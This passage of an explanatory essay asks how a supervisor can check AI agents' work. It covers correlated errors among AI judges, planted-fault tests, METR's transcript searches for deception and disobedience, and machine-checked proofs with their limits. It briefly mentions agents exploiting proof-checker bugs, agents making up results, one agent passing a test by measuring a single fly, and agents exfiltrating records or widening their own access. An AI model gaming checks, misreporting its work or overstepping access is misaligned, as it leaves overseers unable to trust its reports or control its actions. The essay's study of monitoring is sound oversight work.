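independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would have been worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

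The newest models' errors don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as strong models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI grader.

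AI systems may make some of the same errors only because certain questions are hard for everyone, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions. The problem is clearest in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, but an unexpected event makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. Difficulty explains less in the other studies. It accounted for only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall that Kohli found on the main test, and allowing for it barely changed Hossain and colleagues' result on that set of questions.

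If every model misses a fault, adding another AI reviewer won't help the supervisor, whether the models miss it because it is hard to see or because they learned from the same data.

### Making the reviewers easier to trust

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps most when its errors differ from the first's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Suppose the administrator has a strong reviewer that misses 10 percent of faults. If she adds an equally strong one and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the pair misses 6 percent. If she instead adds a weak one that misses 35 percent, but the correlation is 0.07, the pair misses only 4.5 percent. However, she has to check everything either reviewer flags, and a weak reviewer will probably flag a lot of sound work.

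If the reviewers vote instead, adding weak models can help, but by less than the extra independence suggests. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8 on one set of questions, but its accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 percent. GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, with 93.3 percent. On a second set, accuracy rose from 67.3 to 71.3 percent, and the panel of eleven did best. A vote can also overrule a correct objection that only one reviewer raises, so when a missed fault could kill a patient, the administrator should look at each objection rather than count votes.

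Narrow questions make a reviewer's answers easier to compare and check. The METR investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. The model had to cite the relevant entries, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5. An earlier search for deception had completely missed one type of behaviour. A search aimed at that type found many examples, and follow-up work confirmed at least 96, though the search missed some too. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, but it also found interesting cases of conflict between agents, which none of the twelve searches covered. The administrator should rely mainly on specific questions, such as "What does each program do with a blank?", and treat an open-ended search as a source of leads.

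Planted faults show how often a reviewer fails, and the hospital can test an AI reviewer on hundreds of them without tiring it. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78 and 97 percent. Testing two reviewers on the same faults also shows whether the second is worth having. If each misses 10 out of 100, they should share about one miss by chance. If they share six, they have a common blind spot, and the hospital can see which faults both miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using examples whose right answers people already know to measure the judges' shared errors and choose how to combine their votes.

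The METR investigators used this approach to check dates and times. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so analysis agents estimated the times from clues such as a clock reading. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by a few minutes at most. In a larger test, about 139,000 known times were hidden and then estimated from the ones nearby. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clues. The test could use only actions with known times, so it provided little evidence about accuracy in the stretches where errors were most likely. Tests that use planted faults have the same weakness, because people plant the kinds of faults they already know about.

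Of these measures, only human spot checks end the chain of checkers with a person. They work best on a random sample that includes items the reviewers passed. The METR investigators read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but analysis agents had usually chosen the excerpts. Reading what a reviewer selected can reveal a false claim, but not an important event that the reviewer left out. If the administrator is willing to accept an error rate of up to one in 20, then by the 3/q rule she would need to read about 60 randomly chosen items that her reviewers passed and find nothing wrong. She would probably recognise a fault if each item were a patient's raw readings next to the alarm's score, but not if it were a statistical method she had never studied.

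## Can a result be checked without following the work behind it?

The administrator can't judge a statistical method she has never studied, but for some kinds of work she wouldn't have to. An agent can attach a certificate to its result, which is evidence that anyone can verify without following how the agent found the result. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 isn't prime. Machine-checked proofs are the most powerful certificates. In November 2026, one settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone could have read the proof.

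### How a proof checker works

Suppose someone claims that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Nobody could test every pair, but a short proof covers them all. Every even number is twice a whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the claim in a precise language and adds a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The check is the same whether an agent guessed the proof or found it after ten thousand failed attempts. A reader needs to trust the kernel and understand the claim.

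Reviewers struggled to check very long proofs well before AI wrote any. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that took up some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were only "99% certain" it was correct and could not check all the computations. Hales and others completed a machine-checked version in 2014.

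The Riemann proof was far longer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote it with Claude and released 17.4 million lines of Lean with a four-page note that doesn't contain the argument. At 500 lines an hour, reading the code full-time would take more than 17 years. Other people rebuilt the proof on their own computers and ran several checkers on it. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof.

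Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 AI became very good at finding them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a user can check the same proof with several programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it has no programming mistakes. A second version of con-leche, written in another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs it. Two AI reviewers often make the same mistakes, but de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions of con-leche.

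An agent might also exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, nevertheless puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends its strictest checks for them.

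A proof checker is also useful when a proof is wrong. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares. A referee declined to look for the error and suggested that he have AI agents write the proof in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean, but putting the proof into it forced him to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. He could trust this finding even though the agents had written most of the Lean code.

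### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a certificate to check the work of a team far too large for anyone to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do.

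OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the search. They asked separate groups of agents either to prove that the motion always stays smooth or to find a breakdown. They also set easier problems, including one about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, which the staff hadn't expected. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. Later they used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

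The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work to read it all.

Lean checked only the finished argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was equivalent to the one mathematicians had set out to prove. The exact wording matters because the official problem can be solved by finding a breakdown in a fluid under a smooth outside force. The agents found one, but their proof doesn't settle whether a breakdown can happen without an outside force.

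### What the certificate leaves out

The announcement set off a dispute that no proof checker could resolve. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged that rumours about the pair's progress had prompted its own effort. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the work the pair had done using its models, though he did not claim to know that they had.

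OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. It also said the two teams' proofs differ significantly, and recognised that the pair had been first on one of the related problems. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

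The certificate can't show whether the agents thought of every idea themselves or the model had learned some of them from unpublished drafts, because the kernel would accept the same proof either way. To find out, an investigator would need records of what went into the model's training and what the agents read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

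A proof also doesn't show how the agents behaved. The kernel would have accepted a correct proof from the agents in METR's investigation, even though they had not followed their instructions.

In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts reviewed another OpenAI proof, this one about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier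 work behind it.

The committee was still comparing definitions with the standard ones on 3 November and reported on 25 November that it had finished. The Riemann proof took only a day to certify, partly because people had written its statement for Lean's library years earlier.

A certificate doesn't provide understanding either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement historic but says that human understanding, which the institute's prize rules also take into account, will be arduous to reach. The hospital would have a practical reason to want people to understand its alarm, because somebody will have to change it when the wards get new monitors.

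### Proofs about software

People can also prove that a program has certain properties, although this used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Software converted existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no permitted input could cause a failure. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

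The guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Even within those limits, the number of possible inputs is more than 150 million digits long, so testing could never have covered them all.

But a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The administrator would learn nothing about the fault from proofs that the eight sepsis programs never crash, because none of them does. Some software can be checked against a fuller specification. For example, Claude also proved that Linux's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. The administrator's alarm has no such standard, so somebody has to write its specification.

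### Turning a request into rules

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes the specification. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A language model extracts the costs and dates from the record and turns the request into formal rules. A logic program then applies the rules to the facts. The trip is within budget, but it fails the date rule because the hotel stay starts a day before the flight lands.

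The logic program never reads the agent's explanations, so persuasive explanations can't affect its verdict. In tests on seven agent models, FormalJudge was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than an AI judge working alone. The gain was about 9 percentage points on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, and 28 points on detecting agents that had made up results. A small model using the method to look for deception by a model ten times its size was right more than 90 percent of the time.

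However, Zhou and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three leading AI models as the truth, so the figures measure agreement with those models, which may share mistakes, rather than with people. The proof also covers only the last step. If the language model misreads a date or writes the wrong rule, the logic program will confirm a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from these earlier steps.

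Their trip example contains such a rule. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formal version requires only that it not start before that day. A hotel booked from 20 March would satisfy the rule but leave the traveller without a room for the first four nights.

### Proving the wrong thing

People still have to judge whether a specification matches what somebody meant, even in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers, many with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined what such code establishes. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume so.

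Even reading the statement being proved can be a lot of work. The essential definitions for one recent proof, a classification of the building blocks of symmetry, fill about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest ones. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that an AI system proved it.

That evidence is good only if a mistake would have made the statement false. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

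Suppose the administrator asks her agents to prove this rule:

if a patient's record contains a blood pressure below 70, the score is high.

The agents prove the rule, and the kernel accepts the proof. But they took "record" to mean the data that the scoring program receives after the cleaning program has removed every reading below 70. No record contains such a reading, so the rule never applies. It would hold even if the scoring program rated every patient as healthy. The code meets its specification even though a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed still gets a reassuring score.

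She could discover this without reading the proof by asking for an example of a patient the rule applies to, which the agents couldn't produce. If she changes "record" to mean the readings as they come from the monitor, the agents can't prove the rule until they repair the programs. But a program that gives every patient a high score would also satisfy the new rule, so she also needs a limit on false alarms.

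In a long project, formal statements can also move away from what people meant. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this statement drift in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision, using a shared blueprint to guide the planning, proving and review. A supervisor can compare such a blueprint with her intentions instead of reading the code, which is much longer.

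### When is the result enough?

The administrator has to measure how often the alarm will wake a doctor for nothing, because that depends on the patients and can't be proved from the code alone. Some other work can be neither proved correct nor clearly measured.

| Kind of work | Best available check | What the supervisor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorems | Machine-checked proof | Whether the statement is the intended one |
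| Bounded software properties, such as never crashing | Machine-checked proof | Whether the property and its limits cover what matters |
| Performance in use, such as how many sepsis patients an alarm catches | Tests and measured outcomes | Whether the cases tested resemble future ones |
| Strategy, policy and research judgement | Evidence, argument and past record | Whether the advice is good |

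Even when research ends in a proof, the judgement that guided it can't be checked the way the proof can. OpenAI's staff moved their agents to Navier–Stokes because they judged it the most promising problem, and nobody could have verified that choice beforehand. The proof showed within days that they had chosen well, but a hospital that closes a ward on its agents' advice may never find out so clearly whether it was right. Jacobs, in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, notes that developers can train models most easily on tasks with a definite pass or fail, and less easily on ethical or creative ones. Agents may therefore improve fastest at the work that is easiest to check.

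Mathematical papers without a formal proof still need close reading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that examined 11 OpenAI preprints without a proof checker and found significant mistakes in every one.

A supervisor can rely on the result alone if the certificate covers everything she wants from it and the agents could do no harm while producing it. Agents that look for a proof on a sealed computer, without anyone's private data, nearly meet both conditions. The Navier–Stokes agents had more freedom, since they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI monitored them throughout. Even checking a certificate carries some risk. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that Claude had written, he ran them in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

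The sepsis agents handle patients' records and write software for the wards. Even a valid proof about the alarm wouldn't reveal that one of them had sent records outside the hospital, copied another company's code or given itself wider access. The administrator has to guard against these actions separately, by limiting what the agents can reach and having someone check the logs.

Where tests are the best available check, she also needs to know how the agents passed them, because the agent in the fruit-fly laboratory got an acceptable answer by measuring a single fly. If she asks the team whether the hospital should use the alarm at all, she has to judge the answer almost entirely by the evidence and reasoning behind it.
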